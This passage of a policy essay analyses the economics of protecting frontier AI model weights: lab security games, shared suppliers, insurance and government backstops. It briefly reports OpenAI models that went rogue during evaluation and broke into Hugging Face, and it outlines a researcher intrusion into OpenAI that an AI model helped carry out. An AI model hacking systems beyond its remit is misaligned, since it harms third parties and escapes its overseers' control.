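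An outsider could start this cascade by giving one lab a subsidy of just over $0.75 billion. If protection cost $4 billion, one lab adopting it would not be enough, because the next would gain only $2.5 billion by following. Two labs would have to adopt it together before the third joined. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) showed in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group able to tip an industry is also the cheapest to persuade.

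A lab might not need a subsidy to invest in security if its rivals could see that it had invested. In the three-lab example, a lab that expected the others to follow would pay $2 billion instead of facing an expected loss of $8.75 billion. Varian similarly finds that in the weakest-link case, the parties end up at the best stable level if they choose in turn and each can see the earlier choices. But labs reveal little about their security, so a rival may not notice an improvement or may not believe it is real.

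Tipping also fails if one lab's costs are too high. If protection cost one lab $6 billion, that lab would decline it even if its rivals were perfectly secure, because protection would save it only $5 billion. Such a lab would need a permanent subsidy or a common mandatory standard. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ and to disasters that can happen only once.

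### When better security sends the thief next door

A burglar alarm with a sign outside may protect one house by sending the burglar to the neighbours. For this reason, Kunreuther and Heal treat protection against theft as a different kind of problem from airline security. If attackers move to the easiest target, one lab's spending shifts risk to its rivals, and the labs may spend too much in total.

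Suppose a thief will steal a model from one of two labs. The victim loses $10 billion and the other lab loses nothing. The chance that the thief picks lab A is z_B/(z_A + z_B), where z_A and z_B are the two labs' security budgets, so each lab can shift risk to the other by spending more. In equilibrium, each spends $2.5 billion. Each then has a 50% chance of losing its model, the same as if both had spent an equal token amount, so their combined $5 billion is wasted. Daron Acemoglu, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar studied this problem in networks in 2016 and found that overspending can occur when an attacker chooses targets strategically.

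How much this matters depends on how much a lab loses when its rival is robbed. Let *s* be that loss as a share of what the lab would lose if it were robbed itself. Diverting a thief to its rival then saves the lab only (1 − *s*) of the loss from being robbed, so each lab in the example spends (1 − *s*) × $2.5 billion. At *s* = 1, neither lab spends anything, because each loses the same amount whichever one is robbed.

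When two labs' models are nearly equal, either lab can easily divert a thief to the other, but it gains less by doing so. If the thief sells a cheap copy, both labs lose customers whichever model was stolen, so *s* is high. Lawsuits, investigations and damaged reputations fall mostly on the victim, which lowers *s*. A spy agency that keeps the model for its own use takes no customers from either lab, so the victim's embarrassment may be the main private loss, and *s* could be quite low.

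Security spending that is too high for the labs may not be too high for society. If better security also stops some attacks, a lab that spends to divert attackers to its competitor may come closer to spending what society wants.

Diversion also requires the thief to know which lab is weaker. In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who know how vulnerable targets are on average but not which ones are weaker. More attackers join until their expected reward no longer exceeds the cost of an attack. When one target improves its defence, the average reward falls and some attackers give up, so every target faces fewer attacks. In this case firms spend too little, because each ignores the benefit to the others.

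For example, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in 1998 that LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, also benefited car owners who did not have it, because thieves could not tell which cars had it.

Publishing security ratings can deter attackers and persuade rivals to invest in security, but it also shows attackers which lab is easiest to attack. This danger is smaller if all the leading labs reach a similar level of security before anyone publishes.

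### Suppliers, testers and staff that labs share

A single break-in at a shared supplier can also affect several labs. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to rent computing power from Amazon and Microsoft, and both used Nvidia's chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI research, has separate chapters on hardware suppliers, software suppliers and personnel.

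Labs can sometimes be safer sharing a supplier. If three labs keep near-equal models in three separate places, each with an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance that thieves get at least one model is about 14%. If all three use one data centre with a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes everything, that chance falls to 5%. Losing all three models would do more harm than losing one, but less than three times as much if the models are close substitutes. But a shared site would attract more determined attackers because it holds more to steal, so it would need much better protection than each separate site.

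Contractors may work for several labs at once. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had kept confidential material on projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some evaluators also work with several labs. Willison (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute tested both Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for their ability to find security flaws. An intruder at such an institute might learn about weaknesses in several companies' models, though evaluators can usually test a model without a copy of its weights.

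Employees who change jobs carry methods from one lab to another. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. Even if nobody copies any files, an attacker can target a careful lab's training method at the least careful company where somebody knows it.

Labs also use much of the same open-source software. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) describes how hackers took over a developer's account and published two infected updates to a programming library. The attack could have let them create fake OpenAI applications that Apple computers would accept as genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data, intellectual property or internal systems. Attackers got further a month later, when they compromised two employees' devices through infected web-development software and took credentials from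 OpenAI's code repositories, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports. The same campaign hit more than 170 software packages in one day.

RAND's recommendations for SL5 include using only software that a lab wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. The online essay *Implications of the AI security gap* suggests that labs may be far from meeting this recommendation, guessing that a list of all the software their researchers use would be longer than the essay.

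Checking shared software is a total-effort problem, so free-riding is likely. Suppose a thorough review would cost $300 million and save each of three labs $200 million. Together they would gain a net $300 million, but no lab would pay for the review alone. If one lab would save $400 million, it would buy the review and the others would benefit for free.

Damage can also spread from one AI company to another without a common supplier. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its models, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

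### The Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how, on 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code through its public help forum. The forum ran on software from another company, Discourse, and that software relied on an open-source program for reading images. A flaw in that program gave the researchers control of the forum. A separate weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

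Some of those accounts were connected to other services. The researchers used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository, to prove they had access, and then stopped. They reached the code less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw, with help from Anthropic's models. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that they used Claude Opus 5 to exploit the forum flaw and combine it with the sign-in weakness.

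OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after receiving the report, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later. The researchers did not report reaching any model weights. They say the employees' accounts might also have given access to email and chat services, but they did not test this.

The incident illustrates a weakest link inside one company. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, explicitly excluded the forum, presumably because another company ran it. Attackers have no reason to avoid systems that the programme excludes. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the weakness on its own side and nothing for their work on the forum.

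The image program also links OpenAI to many other companies. rootxharsh and colleagues later traced it through software at Slack, Meta and GitHub, among others. Fixing a flaw in the program helps all of them, but each can leave someone else to look for it. OpenAI has since paid more attention to its outside connections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that on 6 November OpenAI and Hacktron announced joint work on the problem.

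### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that fears being the only one to invest can promise to act if its rivals do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains several promises of this kind. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now describes catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if careful developers paused while others continued.

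Most of the new promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
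| A competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the two-lab example, A's promise to follow can make investing worthwhile for B. B would expect to pay $4 billion instead of $9 billion, which is less than the $7.5 billion it would lose if neither invested. B can believe the promise because A saves $1 billion by keeping it. But if both labs only promise to follow, both may wait forever.

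Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only if all of them have strong protections, so one careless lab is enough to release it from the promise. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

That leaves out the case where several labs have near-equal models and one is careless, which is where the weakest-link problem is worst. Anthropic makes some unconditional commitments that apply there. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. But it recommends security roughly at SL4 for the most dangerous models only as a standard for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to meeting such standards alone.

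Anthropic's argument is more convincing for pauses than for security budgets. If only one lab stops training, it loses its lead and other labs still build the dangerous models. But a lab that secures its weights when others don't still protects its own customers and leaves thieves one fewer lab to steal from. The earlier table shows that this is worth paying for even when rivals are careless. The argument is stronger for security measures that slow research a lot, because their main drawback is also lost time.

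Cooperation could make security cheaper. Anthropic also writes in the policy that developers or governments bound by a credible safety agreement would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Each could then defend against fewer attackers. Such an agreement would have to be very reliable, because a theft cannot be undone.

### How close the models have to be

The weakest-link problem does not require identical models. A thief may accept a worse model if it is much easier to steal. In the earlier contest between a lab and an attacker, an attacker who responds as well as possible to a defence of *z* can expect a net gain of (√V − √z)² from a prize worth V. Suppose a rival's model is worth a fraction *r* of the leader's. The attacker prefers to rob the rival if

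√(rV) − √z_B > √V − √z_A

where z_A is the leader's spending and z_B is the rival's. The next table uses the illustrative $10 billion prize and assumes that the leader spends $2.5 billion. The last column converts the gap in value into time, on the assumption that a model loses half its value every six months.

| Rival's spending (illustrative) | The thief prefers the rival if its model is worth more than | Largest gap between the models |
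|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% of the leader's | 12 months |
| $1 billion | 67% | 3.5 months |
| $2 billion | 90% | 1 month |
| $2.5 billion | 100% | None |

If the labs' defences are similar, a thief will prefer to target the leader even when its lead is only a month or two. But if one lab is almost undefended, the thief will choose that lab even when its model is nearly a year old. Stronger security at the leading lab also makes the thief more willing to settle for an older model, so the security of more of the other labs matters as the leader's security improves.

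The evidence suggests that some models have been similar enough for a thief to use one in place of another. Willison reports that in April 2026 the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. Either would probably have been enough for a thief interested mainly in hacking. But this finding covers one ability at one time, and two models that are equally good at hacking may differ considerably at biology or AI research.

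For some kinds of harm, a model's overall quality matters less than whether it can do one particular thing. If two models can both guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a terrorist has little reason to prefer the one that writes better software. If only the leader's model can do it, stealing the rival's model would not help the terrorist, and the leader's security determines the risk.

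The picture also fits weights better than training methods. One lab's weights can replace another's, but a state that steals training methods may want to combine what several labs know. Each further theft would then add to what the state knows, so protecting one lab's secrets is useful even if another lab has lost its own.

Freely downloadable models limit which labs are worth stealing from. Open models are six to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks, so a thief who wants a hacking tool has no reason to rob a lab whose model is a year old, however poor its security.

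## Whether losses from model theft can be insured

No lab can rule out theft, however much it spends on security and however careful its rivals are, but it could pay an insurer to bear some of the loss. Insurance spreads a loss that might ruin one company across many policyholders. An insurer can also charge careless clients more, or refuse to cover them until they take certain precautions. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that insurers have a commercial interest in reducing risk. Lower risk lets them offer lower premiums, which attract customers, and once they have sold a policy they keep whatever they save by preventing a claim. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

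People take less care when somebody else pays for the damage, a drawback of insurance that economists call moral hazard. Insurers can control it only if they can observe what their clients do.

### How a policy changes the security budget

If an insurer covers part of the illustrative lab's $10 billion private loss at a fixed price and cannot see how much the lab spends on security, the lab will spend only as much as its uninsured share of the loss justifies.

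| Share of the private loss the insurer pays (illustrative) | Lab's yearly security spending | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | $347 million | 4.5% |
| Half | $216 million | 6.3% |
| 90% | $41 million | 14% |
| All | $0 | 20% |

With full cover, the insurer would expect to pay $2 billion a year in claims and would have to charge at least that much. The lab's total cost without insurance is $794 million, so the lab would decline the cover. Insurers usually deal with this problem by making the client bear part of the loss, through a deductible or a cap on payouts.

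If the insurer could observe the lab's security and adjust the premium to match the risk, a fully insured lab would still spend $347 million on security. Each dollar would lower its premium by as much as it lowers the lab's expected loss without insurance. But the insurer would need to inspect a very secretive company. If it got access, it would also hold a list of the lab's weaknesses, which thieves might try to steal.

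### Berliner's conditions

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether insurers can cover a risk. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, applied them to 994 cyber losses from a worldwide database of companies' operational losses. The average loss was about $41 million, but the median was under $2 million, and a policy with a $50 million limit would have covered 92% of the cases in full. They concluded that insurers could manage losses of this size, and that the main obstacles to coverage were correlated losses, scarce data and insurers' limited knowledge of their clients' security.

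Theft of a frontier model meets the most important conditions less well than these ordinary losses do.

| Condition | Ordinary cyber losses | Theft of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 83% of cases affected one firm | Few labs, with shared suppliers and software |
| Known probability | Some data, but the risk changes quickly | Almost no known cases |
| Bounded, measurable loss | Usually moderate | Hard to measure and possibly catastrophic |
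| Limited moral hazard | A serious problem | Worse, because labs are secretive |
| Affordable premium | Often, with low limits | Only for a small part of the loss |

The more unrelated risks an insurer covers, the closer its yearly claims come to their average. FDD (2025), a memo from a Washington research institute, explains why it is difficult for cyber insurers to find unrelated risks. A property insurer can cover houses in Ohio and Florida knowing that one hurricane will not damage them all, but a single software flaw can affect clients anywhere.

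There are only a handful of frontier labs, so no insurer could spread the risk across a large pool of them. An insurer also could not offset the risk with its other business. If a stolen model enabled a wave of cyberattacks, victims might sue the lab, and hospitals and factories covered by the same insurer would claim on their own policies at the same time.

The lack of past cases makes any premium partly a guess. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls missing historical data the core difficulty in insuring AI risks. Biener and colleagues found that insurers respond to uncertainty with high deductibles and low limits. Insurers may also base premiums on the worse end of the plausible range. If an insurer thinks a lab's yearly chance of theft is between 1% and 5% and charges as if it were 5%, the safest labs will find the policy too expensive and the labs that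 know they are careless will buy it, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

It can be hard even to establish that a loss occurred. A house fire is obvious, but a lab may discover years later that somebody copied its weights, and its insurers could then dispute which year's policy should pay. They could also dispute how many sales the lab lost to the theft and how many to ordinary competition.

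A policy could avoid the second dispute by paying a fixed sum once an independent investigator confirms the theft. But if models lose value quickly, the payment could exceed the loss. A lab that received $10 billion for a theft that cost it only $2 billion would profit from the theft. Berliner's public policy criterion requires, among other things, that insurance not reward crime.

### What a $100 billion policy would cost

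Suppose the illustrative lab spends the socially optimal amount on security, leaving a 1.4% yearly chance of theft, and wants cover for a loss of $100 billion. The fair premium, which equals the expected loss, is $1.4 billion a year.

The insurer must also be able to pay $100 billion in the year of the theft. Investors who provide that capital could lose all of it, so they want a higher return than safe bonds pay. If they want an extra 8%, that adds $8 billion a year to the expected loss of $1.4 billion. The total premium is then $9.4 billion, nearly seven times the expected loss.

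An insurer that covered 100 unrelated companies for $1 billion each, with the same 1.4% chance of a claim from each, would also expect to pay $1.4 billion a year. But it would face more than six claims less than once every 1,000 years on average, so $6 billion of capital would almost always be enough. If capital costs 8% a year, holding that much adds only about $0.5 billion to the insurer's annual costs.

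The lab's position is worse than the simple calculation suggests, because the $100 billion loss is an average. In most of the illustrative thefts, the insurer would pay only for the lab's own $10 billion loss. In the 0.9% that lead to a catastrophe, a policy with a $100 billion limit would cover only about 1% of the harm. The fair premium for that policy is about $150 million a year, but the capital still costs $8 billion, so almost the whole price would pay for keeping the money available.

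### The lab's own loss and its liability to others

Covering only the private loss would require much less capital. With the illustrative lab's own security budget, the fair premium is $447 million a year and the capital costs another $800 million a year. A lab with as much cash as Anthropic could survive a $10 billion loss, so it has little reason to pay $1.25 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $447 million.

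Ordinary cyber policies would cover little of the loss from a theft of model weights. The typical policies that Biener and colleagues describe pay for business interruption, extortion, crisis management and the restoration of data that an attacker has altered or destroyed. A lab whose weights are copied still has them, so it has no data to restore. Its largest loss would be part of its lead over competitors, which these policies do not list as covered.

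Insurance for liability to others could do more to improve security, because it would make a lab pay in advance for harm it now ignores. If a lab bought full cover for the external loss and the insurer could adjust the premium to the lab's security, the lab would spend the socially optimal $1,314 million on security. But few labs would choose to buy this cover, because a lab that cannot pay the full damages gains little by insuring them. Under strict liability, the illustrative lab with $131 billion would expect to pay only about $50 million a year in damages. Full cover would cost at least $1.3 billion a year before any charge for capital, so the lab would probably buy it only if the law required it.

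Demand for liability cover may still grow. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the US administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

### How much cover labs can buy

The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that companies worldwide paid about $15 billion for cyber insurance in 2024. The illustrative $9.4 billion premium would be more than half of that total. A single insurer commonly offers tens of millions of dollars of cover, and large companies combine policies from several insurers to get more.

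OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* report that Insurance Journal (2025) relays. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar legal claims the company could face. Even $300 million is only 3% of the illustrative lab's private loss. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for AI model providers.

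OpenAI also considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive makes the parent set money aside, which can help after a loss, but it doesn't spread the loss to anyone else. Econofact notes that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so labs were already paying for large losses themselves, even without any theft of weights.

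### When the thief is a government

Insurers have long refused to cover war, because it can damage many clients at once. In 2017, Russia's NotPetya cyberattack cost the pharmaceutical company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The judges thought the exclusion covered military action, not an attack on a drug company's computers. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

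In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. The rule took effect for new and renewed policies on 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the policies must exclude attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also set out how the insurer and the client will decide whether a state was responsible.

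The minimum exclusion might not apply to the theft itself, because a spy agency that quietly copies a model does not stop a country from functioning. Some policies go further and exclude all losses from state cyber operations. A lab with such a policy would have no cover against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

If five of the illustrative lab's 20 percentage points of risk come from states that it cannot stop, its best budget still leaves an 8.9% chance of theft. A policy that excludes theft by states would leave more than half of that risk uninsured, and this is the part the lab most needs help with. The policy would mainly cover risk that the lab can reduce by itself.

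Proving who stole the model could also delay payment for years, because intelligence agencies may be unwilling to reveal their evidence and the accused government will usually deny responsibility.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Insurers have also started to exclude AI from other kinds of policy. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO policy forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another applies only to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and the third only to bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work.

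Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI define it as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition includes nearly everything a frontier lab sells. If somebody used a stolen model to hurt people, the lab's insurer could argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI and are therefore excluded, even though the lab never gave the thief access.

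Some insurers want broader exclusions. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes "absolute" exclusions that eliminate cover whenever AI use or development is involved. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By November, the exclusions were also spreading to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

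The insurers are mostly reacting to uncertainty, since they have seen few losses. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in October. Doyle warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion. A colleague added that AI will often be one cause among several, so insurers will struggle to separate it from the risks they already cover. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when more coverage is available, but the point about causes is sound.

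In 2025 the startup Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's, began to cover businesses against AI tools that perform worse than promised. The policies have modest limits and suit errors such as a chatbot quoting a customer the wrong price, which produce many small claims that insurers can learn from. The theft of a frontier model would cause a loss too large for such limits, and insurers have no similar record of claims from which to estimate the risk.

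### Whether insurers make their clients safer

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at countless businesses. However, Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore concluded in 2020 that cyber insurers had done little to improve their clients' security, and a 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that the hoped-for improvements had not yet fully appeared.

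Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021. Many refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. This probably improved security, but security firms and regulators were also recommending against password-only logins, so it is difficult to say how much insurers contributed. The same approach is limited for model theft because insurers learned what to require from thousands of ransomware claims, and they have no similar record of stolen models.

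In theory, insurance could reduce security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, a 2017 paper by Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, models many companies facing attackers who join in until attacks stop being profitable. Without insurance, the companies spend extra on security because they are risk-averse and fear a large loss. Fairly priced insurance removes that fear, and each company cuts its spending to the level a risk-neutral company would choose. Each cut makes attacks a little more profitable, so more attackers join and every company faces more danger.

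One of their numerical examples has a potential loss of 110 units. The next table shows what their formulas give.

| Situation in the model | Security spending per company | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 33 | 20% |
| Fairly priced insurance | 29 | 26% |
| Fairly priced insurance, with a regulator setting the spending | 39 | 13% |

The number of attackers rises by 30% when insurance becomes available, even though the insurer can check exactly what each company spends on security. Checking doesn't solve the problem because neither a company nor an insurer in a competitive market benefits from the protection that one company's spending gives to others. A monopoly insurer does take attackers' reactions into account, but it can gain by requiring less security, because companies will pay higher premiums when the danger is greater.

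The result applies only partly to frontier labs, because Massacci and colleagues deliberately left out advanced, targeted campaigns and assumed there are so many companies that no single one can affect the number of attackers. A leading lab is a large enough target that its security alone could discourage attackers. The regulator's higher figure is still relevant because it shows that insurance and minimum security standards can work together.

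### Two American backstops

When private insurers will not cover a risk that a government wants companies to take, the government can promise to help pay for the largest losses. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents and for terrorism.

In the 1950s insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a reactor accident, and utilities would not build reactors without more coverage. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and limited operators' total liability to $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a pool that the industry funds.

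| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large US reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Nobody is liable, and Congress decides whether to help | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners don't pay into the second layer until an accident exhausts the first, and then they pay in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor. No accident has yet required this. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. Specialist insurers still provide the first layer. In *Data centers are reviving US nuclear construction*, Snape (2026) expects them to cover the nuclear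 risk of the new reactors too.

Under the terrorism programme, the government shares insurers' losses instead of limiting liability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created the programme and requires commercial insurers to offer the cover. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that.

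An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums would have a $1 billion deductible. If it faced $11 billion of claims, it would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the rest, or $3 billion in total, and the government would pay $8 billion. The Treasury can later recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies. Neither the insurers nor the government has to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year. In 2019 Congress extended the programme to the end of 2027.

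The programme would probably not help a lab whose weights were stolen. The law covers only acts that endanger life, property or infrastructure and aim to coerce the public or influence the government, and a secret theft does neither. A later attack using the model might qualify, and the programme would then help the victims' insurers.

### Applying them to AI

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes that the government introduce a federal backstop for AI in stages, with layers like those of the Price–Anderson Act. Allen also wants a database of AI incidents so that insurers can count them. FDD proposes a federal reinsurance programme for cyber risks in general, and says Congress could design it to put no taxpayer money at risk.

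Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) suggest in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the labs own an insurer together. This mutual would set standards, review incidents at member companies and pay for shared safety research. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that insures AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the field. But a mutual would address an important weakness of ordinary insurance, because each lab would pay for the others' carelessness and so have a reason to insist on inspections. The inspectors would come from an industry that understands the technology.

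A mutual would still be small. The nuclear pool spreads its second layer over about 95 reactors, whereas there are perhaps five frontier labs. If each of five labs had to pay $100 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, the pool would raise $500 billion, or 5% of the illustrative $10 trillion. Because a theft has a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, each lab's share would average $0.9 billion per theft, which would raise its optimal security budget from $347 million to $367 million. The inspections might therefore improve security more than the payments would.

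Carpenter's proposal costs much less. The US government already makes insurers estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and Carpenter would extend the exercise to the most severe AI risks. Insurers could learn how many of their policies would pay out at once if somebody used a stolen model against, say, hospitals, but they would learn little about how likely a theft is.

### Whether a cap subsidises risk

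A company that does not have to pay for its largest possible accidents receives a subsidy and may take too little care. Estimates of this subsidy for nuclear power vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The result depends mainly on the assumed likelihood of the worst accidents, and that likelihood would be even harder to agree on for AI.

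A cap's effect on labs also depends on how much they could lose without one. Suppose the law limited the illustrative lab's liability to $16 billion.

| What the lab could lose without a cap (illustrative) | Security budget without a cap | Budget with a $16 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $131 billion in cash | $373 million | $350 million |
| A company worth $1 trillion | $516 million | $350 million |

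Bankruptcy already limits what a lab can pay, so a liability cap makes a substantial difference only to richer labs. If the cap made investors more willing to fund risky models, it could also cause harm that would not appear in the security budget.

A government can offer a backstop without a cap and charge for it. It can borrow after a disaster instead of holding $100 billion in advance, so it could offer the illustrative lab full cover for the external loss at the fair premium of $1.3 billion a year. If it adjusted the premium to the lab's security, the lab would spend the socially optimal amount. Taxpayers would carry the risk that private investors wanted $8 billion a year to bear, and a $10 trillion loss would equal almost two years of US federal revenue. The government would also have to estimate the chance of theft, with no more past cases to work from than insurers have.

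Taxpayers may end up covering losses even if the government refuses to offer a backstop. In September 2025 the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover, a carmaker, after a cyberattack stopped its production and endangered its suppliers. The company had reportedly failed to arrange cyber insurance before the attack. A government would face much stronger pressure to pay after a catastrophe involving a stolen model, and by then it could no longer charge the lab a premium or require better security in return.

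## Who should pay for defence against states: nuclear and defence-industry precedents

A government can also pay before a disaster, by helping to defend companies that hostile states are likely to attack. The United States has already faced this choice with nuclear power plants and weapons manufacturers, and it divided the cost differently in each case.

### Four principles

Environmental law often makes the polluter pay. By that principle, a lab should pay for all the security its models need, because nobody could steal a dangerous model if the lab had not trained it. The people who benefit from protection can pay for it instead, as ships calling at British ports pay for lighthouses. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Taxpayers fund national defence because it is a public good. An army that protects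 one resident also protects the neighbours, so few people would pay for it voluntarily.

Suppose the illustrative package that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 1% costs $5 billion a year. It would reduce the lab's expected losses by $1.9 billion a year and everyone else's by $17.1 billion.

| Who should pay (illustrative) | The lab's part | Everyone else's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk | $5 billion | Nothing |
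| Whoever benefits, in proportion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply | Locking down its own network | Tracking foreign spies |
| Taxpayers, for national defence | Defence against criminals | Defence against states |

The lab would willingly pay $0.5 billion for the package, since it prefers the package to ordinary measures at any price below $694 million. At $5 billion, it would accept the package only if forced to. But having to pay the full price also gives the lab a reason to consider whether a model that needs so much protection is worth training. That reason largely disappears if taxpayers cover most of the bill. Taxes also distort the economy, and US budget guidance long assumed that each tax dollar costs society an extra 25 cents. That would add about $1.1 billion to the public's $4.5 billion share.

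The public-good argument is stronger for a warning about a foreign hacking group than for a guard outside one data centre. The warning can help every lab at almost no extra cost, while the guard protects only that building, although everyone benefits if the guard prevents a catastrophe.

### Reactors and enemies of the United States

Early in 1966 a Florida utility applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked the Atomic Energy Commission to consider whether Cuba might bomb them. The commission refused, and in September 1967 it made that refusal a general rule.

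The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) says that a company applying for a reactor licence need not provide measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule is still in force as section 50.13 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The 2026 rules for new kinds of reactor contain the same wording, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

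Siegel took the commission to court and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) records the commission's three main reasons. First, a civilian company could not realistically predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand it. Second, the risk of enemy attack was "shared by the nation as a whole", and Americans traditionally relied on the military for defence against it, so all citizens shared the cost. Third, a public hearing was a bad place to discuss secret information about weapons and defences.

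The judges decided only that Congress had left this choice to the commission, not that the commission had chosen well. They understood the commission to have essentially concluded that requiring every applicant to prove its plant safe from foreign enemies would stifle civilian nuclear power, and they saw no conflict with what Congress intended.

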